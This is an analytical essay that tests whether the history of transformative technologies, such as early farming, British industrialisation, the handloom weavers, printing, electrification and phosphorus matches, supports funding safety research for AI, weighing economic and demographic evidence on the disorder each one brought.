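# Historical analogies for transformative technology, and whether they justify investment in safety research

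## What is argued from the history of technology?

People often reason by historical analogy about technologies whose effects nobody has yet seen. To predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to work, war or government, they look at what steam power, electricity or nuclear weapons did, and infer that AI will do something similar. Some point to the disorder that earlier technologies brought, meaning serious harm during a technological transition (deaths, lost livelihoods, conflict or failing institutions). They expect the same of AI, and conclude that somebody should pay now for safety research, or research meant to reduce the harm a technology does. Others point out that past technologies left people better off in the end, and conclude that AI calls for no special effort. Both inferences have several steps, and history can support only some of them.

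### General-purpose technologies and the rarer kind

Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. Such a technology spreads across most of the economy, improves over a long time and prompts further inventions. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, spells out what these three features require. To count as pervasive, a technology must be used in many industries and for many different purposes. Screws don't qualify because factories of every sort use them, but only to fasten things. Ding and Dafoe also exclude aircraft engines because they have few applications, even though aircraft improved for decades and prompted other inventions. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy.

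The electric factory is an example of how one invention depends on others. Before electrification, a single steam engine drove all the machines in a plant through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor saved hardly any energy. The large gains came only after they rebuilt the plant so that each machine ran on its own motor, which required better machine tools and better ways of storing electricity. Such delays are normal. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, and that the effects of steam and electricity took a long time to appear.

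*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three conditions because it is used in nearly every sector, continues to improve, and makes new inventions possible in medicine, finance and elsewhere. That seems right. Calling AI a general-purpose technology means predicting that it will spread widely and that its largest effects will come indirectly, through other inventions. But none of the three conditions concerns harm, so meeting them doesn't show whether AI will hurt people as it spreads.

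Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. He argues that general-purpose technologies typically lead to broad economic, military and political change, but very gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions slow them down. AI is beginning to look like one of these. It could also become a revolutionary technology if it replaces human labour in most domains. The only two close analogues he finds for such a change in world history are the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Revolutionary technologies are more commonly called transformative technologies, meaning technologies with effects on society comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

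The inferences that history supports about AI depend on which kind of technology AI is. A forecaster who argues from history picks a reference class, the set of past cases used for the forecast, and finds the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. General-purpose technologies form a reference class of modest size. Garfinkel counts two transformative technologies, and a base rate taken from two cases can only be zero, one half or one. History also cannot settle whether AI belongs in that class, because that depends on whether AI will replace most human labour, which itself has to be forecast.

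### The comparisons in use

"AI is the new electricity" is probably the most common of these comparisons. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularised it in a 2017 speech at Stanford, and a Google search by Ding and Dafoe in January 2020 returned about 37,000 hits for the exact phrase. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity". Remarks like these convey little except that AI will be important. The comparison is more substantial when someone uses it to argue for a policy.

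On 26 November 2025, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) heard two witnesses for its study of how to regulate AI. One member, Mr. Hardy, told them that scientists had once said a person travelling by car at 100 km an hour would die, though he gave no source, and that in the 2000s many people expected the internet to put an end to work. He asked what was so different now, given all the technology of the last hundred years, and why there was a hurry to legislate.

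Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him. The institute is a non-profit that has warned for years that AI more capable than any human could escape control and kill everyone. Bourgon conceded that many of those who had warned about earlier general-purpose technologies were wrong about the effects, but said that some were right. Nuclear weapons turned out to be real and catastrophic, he said, and governments treat them very differently from the internet. He denied that this history applies to AI, because a system that can do the kind of thinking people do, and so automate the process of automation, is "different in kind".

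Bourgon's two replies differ on whether history is evidence about AI. In the reply about nuclear weapons, he accepts that the record of past warnings is relevant, but argues that a poor record is little reassurance if one of the few correct warnings concerned a weapon that can destroy cities. When he calls AI "different in kind", he gives up the historical argument. If AI really is unlike the car and the internet, then neither the false alarms about those technologies nor the harms they caused are evidence about AI. That leaves an argument from the nature of the technology, which took up most of Bourgon's testimony.

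Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI carries risks, as many earlier technologies did, and that its great power makes those risks grave, according to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026). The same article reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to put resources into safety research. A month later, Hassabis recommended the safety lessons of the nuclear industry in Dublin, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Mr. Ansari, a witness before Canada's Senate Standing Committee on Human Rights (2026), was more optimistic. He said that AI moves at a dizzying pace, "but we have seen similar transitions in the past", and that with responsible guidance it can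 do a great deal of good.

The analogy chosen for AI can affect which problems policymakers notice. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, by the AI law scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 such analogies, from tool, brain and slave to alien, nuclear weapon and new electricity, along with the policy problems each one highlights. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to wide use, industrial change and inequality, while comparing it to nuclear weapons draws attention to arms races and proliferation. Similarly, people who speak of data as oil tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it and overlook where it came from, while those who speak of it as sunlight want everyone to share it and care less about privacy. Analogies can shift people's judgements without determining them. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who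 read the virus version were more likely to favour public-health remedies, but most still preferred law and order, by a smaller majority than in the beast group.

Maas adds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a metaphor that helps orient an audience, but not for a comparison used to make a forecast. The claim that AI will bring disorder because steam power did, for example, could be false.

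### The disorder argument

People seldom state the argument from disorder in full. Laid out step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Past transformative technologies brought disorder.
2. AI is similar to them in the respects that matter.
3. So AI will bring disorder.
4. Research begun now can reduce that disorder.
5. The research is worth its cost, and would not happen anyway.
6. So governments, companies or charities should fund it.

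Premise 1 is a claim about the past that historians can check. The economist Diane Coyle makes a mild version of it in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*, saying that technological advances rarely raise living standards at once and often lead to profound disruption. Crafts disputes even the most famous case, denying that the First Industrial Revolution is a template for a general-purpose technology doing major damage to workers' living standards.

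Step 3 is an inductive inference from the first two premises, and its strength depends on why the earlier disorder occurred. Some harms are structural, meaning that they follow from how a technology works and nobody can remove them while people still use it. Others are contingent, meaning that they depended on institutions and choices and could have been avoided. A technology that works in a similar way will probably bring a structural harm again. For a contingent harm to recur, the laws, employers and governments of the AI transition would also have to resemble the earlier ones.

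This is a problem for premise 4. The more a harm depended on people's choices rather than on the technology itself, the more research might do about it, but the less confidently we can predict that it will recur. Research can do less about harms built into the technology, beyond reducing the damage. A defender of the disorder argument therefore needs harms that are regular enough to predict and changeable enough to be worth studying. Such harms may well exist, but a list of past disasters does not show which ones they are.

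Garfinkel himself raised a further difficulty with premise 4 in 2018, asking whether people living before an earlier transition could have done anything useful about it. Premise 5 contains two claims. The first is that the research is worth its cost, which is an economic question. The second is that it would not happen anyway, which concerns its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the research and what would have happened without it. Companies have their own reasons to make products that do not injure their customers, so some safety research will get done even if nobody else pays for it. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told reporters in Dublin that AI companies seem not to invest enough time and resources in testing their models because global competition is so hard, as NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years* reports.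 Her explanation is familiar and may be correct, but it is a regulator's impression rather than a measurement of the shortfall.

The relevant history for premises 4 and 5 is that of safety research itself. The disorder historians find, however great, does not bear directly on these premises, because a technology can do terrible damage that no research would have prevented, or that manufacturers would have prevented without prompting.

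### The reassurance argument

The opposite inference has a similar structure: past technologies left people better off, and AI is similar to them in the respects that matter, so AI will also leave people better off without special effort. ITIF, a Washington think tank focused on innovation policy, makes a version of this argument in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It examines the great inventions of the past, the growth of the digital industry and the history of AI research, and finds evolution in all of them. It concludes that the case for stringent regulation fails, since much of that case assumes AI is fundamentally new. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Gradual change can still cause harm, and the extra time it gives people to react helps only if they use it.

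The IMF (2025), in its magazine, is more careful. It is wary of extreme predictions because waves of new technology over 200 years have not produced ever-rising unemployment. If they had, few workers would now be left, performing fewer and fewer tasks. But it immediately raises complications, including an old debate about how quickly new technologies take effect.

As a claim about history, this is compatible with premise 1 of the disorder argument, because living standards can rise over two centuries even if many people lose their livelihoods within two decades. Trajtenberg (2017) accepts both claims in *AI as the next GPT* (GPT here means general-purpose technology). He writes that dismal prophecies about great technological advances rarely come true, but that AI will make many occupations vanish, so policy should look for ways to soften the damage.

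The weakest part of the reassurance argument is the phrase "without special effort". The good outcome it starts from came about while people passed safety laws, founded inspectorates and redesigned dangerous machines. Unless those efforts made no difference, the record doesn't show how technology would have turned out without them. Antoine Guilmain, the lawyer who testified beside Bourgon in Ottawa, draws a more defensible lesson. He told the committee that jurists have long recommended applying old law to new technologies and adapting it case by case, and he insisted that this is not the same as doing nothing.

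The two arguments share premise 2, that AI is similar to past technologies in the respects that matter. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, disputes it in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. She argues that past technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI, and that comparison with the Industrial Revolution gives a false sense of security. She is criticising the use of the comparison to reassure, but if she is right, it doesn't support alarm either, and anyone who wants to fund safety research must find other grounds, as Bourgon does.

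Premise 2 also needs to be judged separately for each outcome. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so the comparison supports a prediction only if AI shares the features that caused the outcome in question. If mills threw weavers out of work because machines replaced their skill faster than they could learn another, the disorder argument holds only if AI replaces skills at a similar pace. If the weavers' grandchildren later found work in new occupations, the reassurance argument holds only if AI leaves some work for people to do. AI might well have the first feature and lack the second. Someone who accepts the comparison as evidence of disruption but not of recovery is therefore not necessarily inconsistent, but does need to explain which features caused each.

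### Three kinds of safety research

Premise 4 does not distinguish between kinds of research. Safety research may aim to improve the technology itself, the way people operate and regulate it, or society's defences against the harm that still occurs. For cars, this would mean research into better brakes, speed limits and the treatment of crash injuries.

In Dublin, Hassabis asked for AI equivalents of all three, according to Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. He wanted alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, which changes the technology. He wanted secure sandboxes, closed environments where developers can test a system before releasing it, which are part of its operation. He also wanted defenders to get new systems first, so that they can fix flaws in existing software before attackers get to them. Bourgon's institute works on regulation as well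 as alignment. It has outlined an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development and has begun to list what governments would need to verify and enforce it.

The disorder argument goes wrong if it slides from one kind of disorder to another. If the history in premise 1 is about lost livelihoods, the research in premise 4 must be research that reduces those losses. A better sandbox does not help a clerk who has lost his job. Alignment does not help him much either, since a system that does exactly what his employer intends may be what replaces him. Trajtenberg, who worries about vanishing occupations, recommends that schools teach analytical, creative and interpersonal skills, and that care work be professionalised. Research into how to do those things well would count as safety research in the sense used here, because it is work on society's defences. It differs greatly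 from the research Hassabis and Bourgon have in mind, and a funder persuaded by the history of the handloom weavers would have reason to fund it first.

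## Did earlier transformative technologies bring disorder?

Premise 1 of the disorder argument is that past transformative technologies brought disorder. Some proponents go further and claim that the agricultural and industrial revolutions harmed most of the people they directly affected, though they accept that benefits came later. On this view, farming made people sicker and shortened their lives for some ten thousand years, and industry caused roughly a century of factory deaths, pollution and disease.

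They make exceptions for vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, which helped people almost immediately and kept helping them. Their explanation is that these inventions do good directly, as a vaccine's only purpose is to prevent illness, whereas a technology that changes production or coordination gives some people more power than others, and those who are already powerful tend to gain most. This is plausible, but it is easy to find such an explanation once the outcomes are known. Electrification also fits it poorly, because electricity transformed production and the transition was fairly mild.

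To test the stronger claim, we need to know who suffered, for how long and compared with what. To judge whether the mills made life worse for a family in a Manchester cellar in 1840, we should compare it with a poor family in 1740, or with the same family in a Britain that never industrialised, rather than use the standards of 1940. Historians can find out something about the first comparison but can only estimate the second.

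### Agriculture

People in the Near East began to farm roughly 12,000 years ago. They left no written account, so the evidence about their health comes mostly from skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood can stunt growth and leave grooves in the tooth enamel and pits in the skull. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (Cohen and Armelagos, 1984) collected studies of skeletons from many parts of the world. Most found more signs of poor health among farmers than among earlier foragers in the same places. The usual explanation is that farmers ate a few starchy crops instead of a varied diet, and lived in permanent settlements where infections spread easily.

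*The Osteological Paradox* (Wood et al., 1992) showed why this evidence is hard to interpret. An infection that kills a child within days leaves no marks on the skeleton, because marks on bone take time to form. More marks could therefore mean that more children were surviving their illnesses. Ages at death are also misleading. A growing population has many children, and therefore many dead children in its cemeteries, even if each child's chance of survival has not changed. Farming populations did grow, which makes their lives look shorter than they were.

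Height avoids some of these problems, but populations also differ in height for genetic reasons. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation suggests relatively reduced health for early European farmers* by comparing the actual heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to this prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. The shortfall shrank over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. The result was weaker when the researchers also allowed for differences in ancestry.

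Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers for some thousands of years, at least in Europe. The European heights don't support a claim of ten thousand years of worse health, since they began to recover well before the end of prehistory. It is also odd to call so long a period a transition. A farmer born two thousand years after farming began in her valley may have been badly nourished, but farming was no longer disrupting her society. Farming also fed far more people than foraging could, so most of those farmers would never have lived without it, which makes it hard to say that farming harmed them.

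### Wages in industrial Britain

Far better records survive for Britain during the Industrial Revolution, usually dated from the 1760s to the 1830s. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of the English working class appeared in 1845, around when, by these figures, wages began to catch up.

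In Allen's model, the pause and the recovery have a single cause. New techniques raised the demand for capital, which pushed the rate of profit from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Saving in the model comes from property income, so higher profits funded more investment. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new techniques, wages rose in line with output. Others blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

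Even on Allen's figures, though, real wages did not fall. Workers got a small share of the gains, which is a good reason for anger, but that does not mean they became worse off.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks that Allen exaggerates the gap. Allen's own method should have given a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, he calculates, and newer data give nearly the same figure. His main objection is about prices. To learn what workers can afford, we divide their money wages by the cost of living. To learn what share of national income they receive, we have to divide by the price of everything the economy produces. The two can diverge, and in Britain they did, because cotton cloth and other exports were getting much cheaper. If w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y real output, then:

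labour's share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1840, wages measured against the price of output had risen by about 34 per cent and output per worker by about 26 per cent, which raised labour's share to about 59 per cent (55.8 × 1.34 / 1.26). Allen, who could adjust wages only for the cost of living, put it at 49 per cent for the same year. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, but the share of land rents fell by almost as much, so capital owners gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

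For premise 1, what wages could buy matters more than labour's share of income. Three estimates all show the average worker's real earnings rising between 1780 and 1840, but by very different amounts. The increase is 12 per cent in the series that Allen cites, 35 per cent in Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's, and 46.5 per cent in Gregory Clark's. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher series.

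Crafts also estimates what would have happened without industrial growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, the economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without a fall in real wages. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, which left it 35 per cent larger than that limit allowed. In the earlier economy, so many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, wages rose by 11.6 per cent. If the population would have grown anyway, average workers were much better off than they would have been without industrial growth. That assumption is questionable, because economic growth was probably one reason the population grew.

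Working hours give the pessimists a better argument. Most wage series start from daily pay and assume that people worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. They divided yearly pay by the daily rate to find how many days a day labourer had to work to earn as much. The number rose from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so some of the growth in income was payment for extra work. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, conclude that the modest rise in wages arguably did not improve people's lives, given longer hours, appalling conditions and higher death rates in towns.

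However, the working year had been getting longer for centuries before factories existed. Humphries and Weisdorf think people worked more partly because there were more goods they wanted to buy, in which case some of the extra work was a choice. Children had also worked long before the mills, at spinning, herding and minding younger children, but industry did more than continue the custom. Humphries (2010), in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied more than 600 working men's autobiographies and found that boys started work younger in the decades around 1800 than before.

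The new industries also employed fewer Britons than people tend to think. Crafts puts textiles, metals and machine-making together at 13.4 per cent of employment in 1851, and much of the remaining industrial work was still traditional, though it is sometimes said that more than a third of the population worked in factories by 1840. Steam can explain very little of the wage pause. It added about 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, when wages were already rising.

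### The handloom weavers

Some people lost much more than the averages show. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, weavers working at home had more yarn than they could use, and their money wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, according to Crafts. Many spinners who had lost their work to the machines became weavers, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

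The power loom then mechanized weaving, as earlier machines had mechanized spinning. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 weavers working at home, and the new factories created relatively few jobs for those they displaced. Family earnings in two Lancashire towns halved in the five years after 1814. By Crafts's figures, weekly pay was back to 75 pence by 1830, which bought less than it had in 1770. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left. Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that some who stayed in the trade in Manchester worked 18 hours a day.

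The decline of the handloom weavers is the clearest case of disorder in the industrial record. We know who lost their livelihoods, the losses were enormous, and they lasted for the rest of many weavers' working lives. It is harder to say how much of the loss the power loom caused. Pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when there were still 240,000 weavers, which suggests that too many people had crowded into a trade that was easy to learn. Mechanisation had also produced the high wages of 1805, and weavers who were ruined by comparison with that year were only somewhat poorer than weavers in 1770.

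The weavers were also a small minority in a country of about 14 million people. The number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, but few middle-aged weavers probably became clerks. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* admitting that machinery could make workers worse off.

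Some of those who lost out fought back. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers rose against threshing machines, which had taken the winter work many of them depended on. Peterloo is less closely linked to technology. In Manchester in 1819, cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 who had come to demand political reform, and killed up to 18 people. Hardship in the textile districts helped bring people there, but the authorities caused the deaths.

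### Disease and death in the towns

British towns were deadly during industrialisation, but *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) shows that they had been even deadlier before the factories came. This weakens the other main charge against industrialisation, that it killed people by crowding them into filthy towns. In the middle of the eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 in England as a whole. Even in market towns of two or three thousand people, 209 to 270 did. By 1850, infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester, the most notorious industrial cities, was no higher than it had been in those market towns a century earlier.

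The long-run trend is also the opposite of what the charge implies. In the last five hundred years, life expectancy in England clearly fell in only one period, from about 1650 to 1750. It rose between 1760 and 1820, while industry and towns were growing fast, then stayed roughly level until the 1870s. This doesn't show that factories improved health. Part of the gain came from smallpox inoculation and, after about 1800, vaccination, which would have saved lives without factories and could have masked the harm that industry did.

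Historians disagree about mortality in large towns after 1820. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that life expectancy in the largest towns fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blames town governments that could not keep up with rapid growth and ratepayers who would not pay for drains or decent housing. Davenport replies that the evidence comes from Glasgow alone for the 1830s, and from Liverpool and Manchester for the 1840s. She accepts that more children aged one to four were dying. But the rise also occurred in the countryside and in Sweden, and lasted until about 1870, so new factories can't be the main cause.

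Davenport suggests that scarlet fever caused the rise in mortality. Doctors saw many cases before 1830 but few deaths. Then severe epidemics broke out in British, American and Scandinavian cities, probably because the bacterium had become more dangerous. In England and Wales, the disease caused 14.8 per cent of deaths among children aged one to four in the 1860s, but only 3.6 per cent in the 1880s. Szreter and Mooney objected that scarlet fever did not strike at the right times and places to explain the rise. Davenport's reply, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021), applied Szreter and Mooney's method of estimating life expectancy and again found no dramatic fall.

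Davenport's case looks the stronger to me on the question of a sudden collapse, but it does not clear industry altogether.

Scarlet fever was deadlier where people lived close together, so children in growing towns were at greater risk than children in villages. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* reports that Liverpool and Manchester were much deadlier for young children than other equally crowded districts, though both cities also took in many destitute Irish migrants. Coal gave people cheaper heat and light, but Vickers and Ziebarth cite an estimate that its smoke accounts for a third of the gap between urban and rural death rates in nineteenth-century Britain.

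### Printing and the wars of religion

Printing is a different kind of case because it changed what people could read long before it changed how most of them lived. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church in 1517. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether printing and the Reformation were connected. Cities with a press might have differed from other cities in other ways, so he used distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. He estimated that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New Media and Competition*, found that competition between printers also helped the Reformation spread.

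These studies make it likely that printing helped Protestantism succeed. They do not measure printing's effect on war, which came later and had other causes too, including princes who saw something to gain. The French Wars of Religion began in 1562, more than a century after Gutenberg. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 and killed millions, mostly through hunger and disease. Europeans had also fought over religion before they had printing. The Hussite Wars broke out in Bohemia in 1419, after the Church burned the reformer Jan Hus, and lasted about fifteen years. Printing may well have made the later wars larger, but nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths to attribute to it.

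### Electrification

The spread of electricity in the United States, mostly between the 1880s and the 1940s, was less disruptive. Vickers and Ziebarth count it as part of a second industrial revolution, in which many people, especially those leaving farms, lost their old work but suffered only temporary ill effects. Kishtainy's account helps explain why. Machines take over some tasks, but new technologies also create tasks for people, such as the work of telephone operators, and from the later nineteenth century these new tasks did more to raise wages than they had in the age of the power loom.

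The telephone operators' later history shows that a mild transition can still leave some workers worse off. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the period from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T replaced most operators in more than half of its telephone network with mechanical switches. Young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have jobs as those who came of age before it, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But women who had already been operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working altogether. Their position resembled that of the handloom weavers, though fewer people were affected and the country was richer.

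Electric power also changed which skills factories needed. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, found that it reduced demand for dexterous manual work, in the middle of the skill range, relative to jobs above and below it. Access to electricity was also unequal. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had it, but only about one in ten farms did. Farm families went without the benefits for decades, though electrification had not made their lives worse than before.

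Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that large technological changes have usually hurt some people badly. There is reasonable evidence that early farming hurt most of the people it affected, but little evidence that industrialization did so in Britain, where the average worker's real wages rose slowly and the worst losses fell on particular trades. Whether anyone could have prevented those losses is a separate question.

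| Case | Who suffered, and how | For how long | What existed before | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Early farmers: poorer nutrition, more infection, shorter stature | Some thousands of years in Europe | Hunger, disease and violence among foragers | Moderate for height, weaker for length of life |
| Industrial Britain: wages | Workers in general: slow growth in pay, long hours | About 1780 to 1840 | Low pay, child labour and a lengthening working year | Strong that wages grew slowly, disputed by how much |
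| Industrial Britain: weavers | Handloom weavers: collapse of earnings, then loss of the trade | About 1806 to 1850 | Much lower pay before the boom in spinning | Strong for the loss, weaker for the power loom's share in it |
| Industrial Britain: towns | Young children above all: infectious disease and coal smoke | About 1830 to 1870 for the rise in child deaths | Higher urban death rates in the eighteenth century | Strong for the deaths, disputed for industry's part |
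| Printing | Civilians and soldiers in the wars of religion | Intermittently, 1540s to 1648 | Religious wars without printing | Good for the Reformation, weak for the wars |
| Electrification | Displaced workers such as telephone operators: lower-paid work or none | A decade or more for those displaced | Earlier waves of mechanisation | Good for operators, limited for workers as a whole |

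## Was that disorder unavoidable?

People who cite past disorder to justify safety research sometimes add that the disorder was unavoidable and that disorder from AI will be too. They could mean that some disorder is certain, that nobody can change how much of it there will be, or that it will not shrink unless somebody deliberately tries to reduce it.

The case for funding fails if nobody can change the amount of disorder, because research would then achieve nothing. It doesn't fail just because some disorder is certain. Some people will certainly die on the roads next year, but how many depends on brakes, speed limits and ambulances. The claim that disorder will not shrink by itself helps the case, since premise 5 says that the research would not happen anyway. But it doesn't show that trying would work, because a harm that nobody can reduce will not shrink by itself either. An advocate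 of funding has to claim both that the harm will persist if people leave it alone and that it will diminish if they act. Stressing that the disorder is inevitable makes step 3 more convincing but premise 4 less convincing.

People who believe an outcome is unavoidable often rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Vickers and Ziebarth cite a version from 1765. Even people who disliked what new technology did to society conceded that they could not stop it, because other countries would outcompete them. That may be a good reason to expect machines to spread, but it is a poor reason to expect a fixed amount of harm, because a country that has to adopt the power loom can still support its weavers.

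Britain did some of this. The Old Poor Law of 1601 made every parish raise taxes for its poor. Parliament passed it after disastrous harvests, long before the factories, but it later supported people whom industrialisation hurt, and a study that Vickers and Ziebarth cite found that it reduced food riots for most of the eighteenth century. In 1834, however, Parliament tried to stop parishes from helping the poor outside workhouses, which it wanted to be dreadful enough to keep people out. The government also failed to deal with coal smoke, even though an official report of 1871 described simple, cheap ways to use coal more efficiently. This is a problem for premise 4, since the research existed and the government did not act on it. Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that none of the successes of past transitions "were foreordained".

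### Structural and contingent consequences

To judge whether people could have avoided a harm, we need to know what produced it. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) proposes a way to find out. Qadri and colleagues object that people who call AI a new printing press rarely say which property of the press matters: how many copies it made, how it threatened established authorities or how fast it changed culture. Each property suggests a different lesson, so they describe a technology by three coordinates, which they call site, governing logic and mechanism.

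The site is the human practice that the technology enters. The telegraph entered journalism, where it shortened the time between an event and its report, and commodity trading, where it gave rise to modern financial speculation. The governing logic is the principle the technology uses to organise its material. A library's card catalogue and a search engine share a logic, because both point the reader to a source. They differ in mechanism, which is the physical or computational means of carrying out the logic.

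The coordinates help to separate a technology's structural consequences, which follow from its mechanism, from contingent ones. One structural consequence of the printing press was the end of scribes' copying errors, because the press could produce thousands of identical texts. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it depended on translations into everyday languages and on local princes who protected the reformers.

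Contingent consequences can still be predictable. If Rubin's estimates are right, a press made a city considerably more likely to turn Protestant, even though the outcome also depended on princes and translators. The disorder argument depends on harms that are both contingent and predictable.

Qadri and colleagues argue that better interfaces and disclosure rules cannot remove structural consequences, because they leave the underlying mechanism unchanged. A chatbot, for example, blends its sources into a single fluent answer, so the reader cannot trace a claim to its origin. Adding citations afterwards, they say, does not undo the blending. They admit that people can dispute which consequences are structural. For instance, it is hard to see why a chatbot gives the answer it does. This may result from the way it learns from huge amounts of text, but it may also result from companies' decisions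 not to publish their training data or fund research into how the models work inside.

The answer also depends on how broadly we describe the technology. A harm may be unavoidable with one mechanism but avoidable in the practice it serves, if another mechanism can do the same job without it. The history of matches is an example.

### One poison under different laws

Manufacturers first put phosphorus in matches in Vienna in 1833, according to Stockman's *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers*. White phosphorus made matches that would strike on any rough surface, but it poisoned the workers who made them. The poison probably entered the body through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone died, and surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw. Workers called the disease phossy jaw. Factories in many countries used white phosphorus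 under different laws, so comparing those countries can show how far the harm depended on policy.

Most governments first tried to make the work safer by requiring ventilation, separate lunch rooms, mouthwash and dental inspections, and by limiting hours (John B. Andrews, in United States Bureau of Labor, 1910). Finland gave up on such rules and banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872, and Denmark followed in 1874. Because the French substitute for white phosphorus did not yet exist, both countries were left with safety matches, which light only on the box. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) gathers many of the later figures.

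| Country | Law on white phosphorus in match factories | Recorded cases of phossy jaw |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban in 1872 | None in the next 35 years or so |
| Denmark | Ban in 1874 | 11 at two hospitals over five years, then none in the 35 years or so after the ban |
| Sweden | Safety rules from 1870, stricter ones from 1897, ban on manufacture in 1920 | 27 in 1901–05, 15 in 1906–10, 6 in 1911–15 |
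| Britain | Duty to report cases from 1891, safety rules, ban from 1910 | 36 in 1894–97 |
| United States | Little regulation, then a heavy tax from 1913 | More than 150, over several decades, that investigators had found by 1910 |

Sweden's rules seem to have helped. Among workers in phosphorus-match factories, cases fell from 24.5 per thousand in 1901–05 to about 10 per thousand in 1911–15, although the later figure is based on only six people. But workers were still losing their jaws more than forty years after the first Swedish law, by which time the disease had disappeared in Finland and Denmark.

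These counts are not very reliable. American government agents who visited 15 factories found 16 definite cases. Andrews then called on workers at home and found 82 cases among workers from just three of those factories. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) reports that the British manufacturer Bryant and May had to pay about £25 in fines and costs for failing to report 17 cases. A few Danish cases may have been missed too. Still, the bans removed the poison, so there is good reason to believe that the disease did stop.

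There is some evidence that careful regulation could have come close to the same result. Ward describes a phosphorus extraction plant that gave its workers free dental care and frequent inspections. Its doctor could remember only one probable case of the disease in twenty years. But Andrews found cases at a modern match factory in Wisconsin that also monitored its workers' teeth carefully. He also reports that the disease persisted in every country that regulated white phosphorus without banning it.

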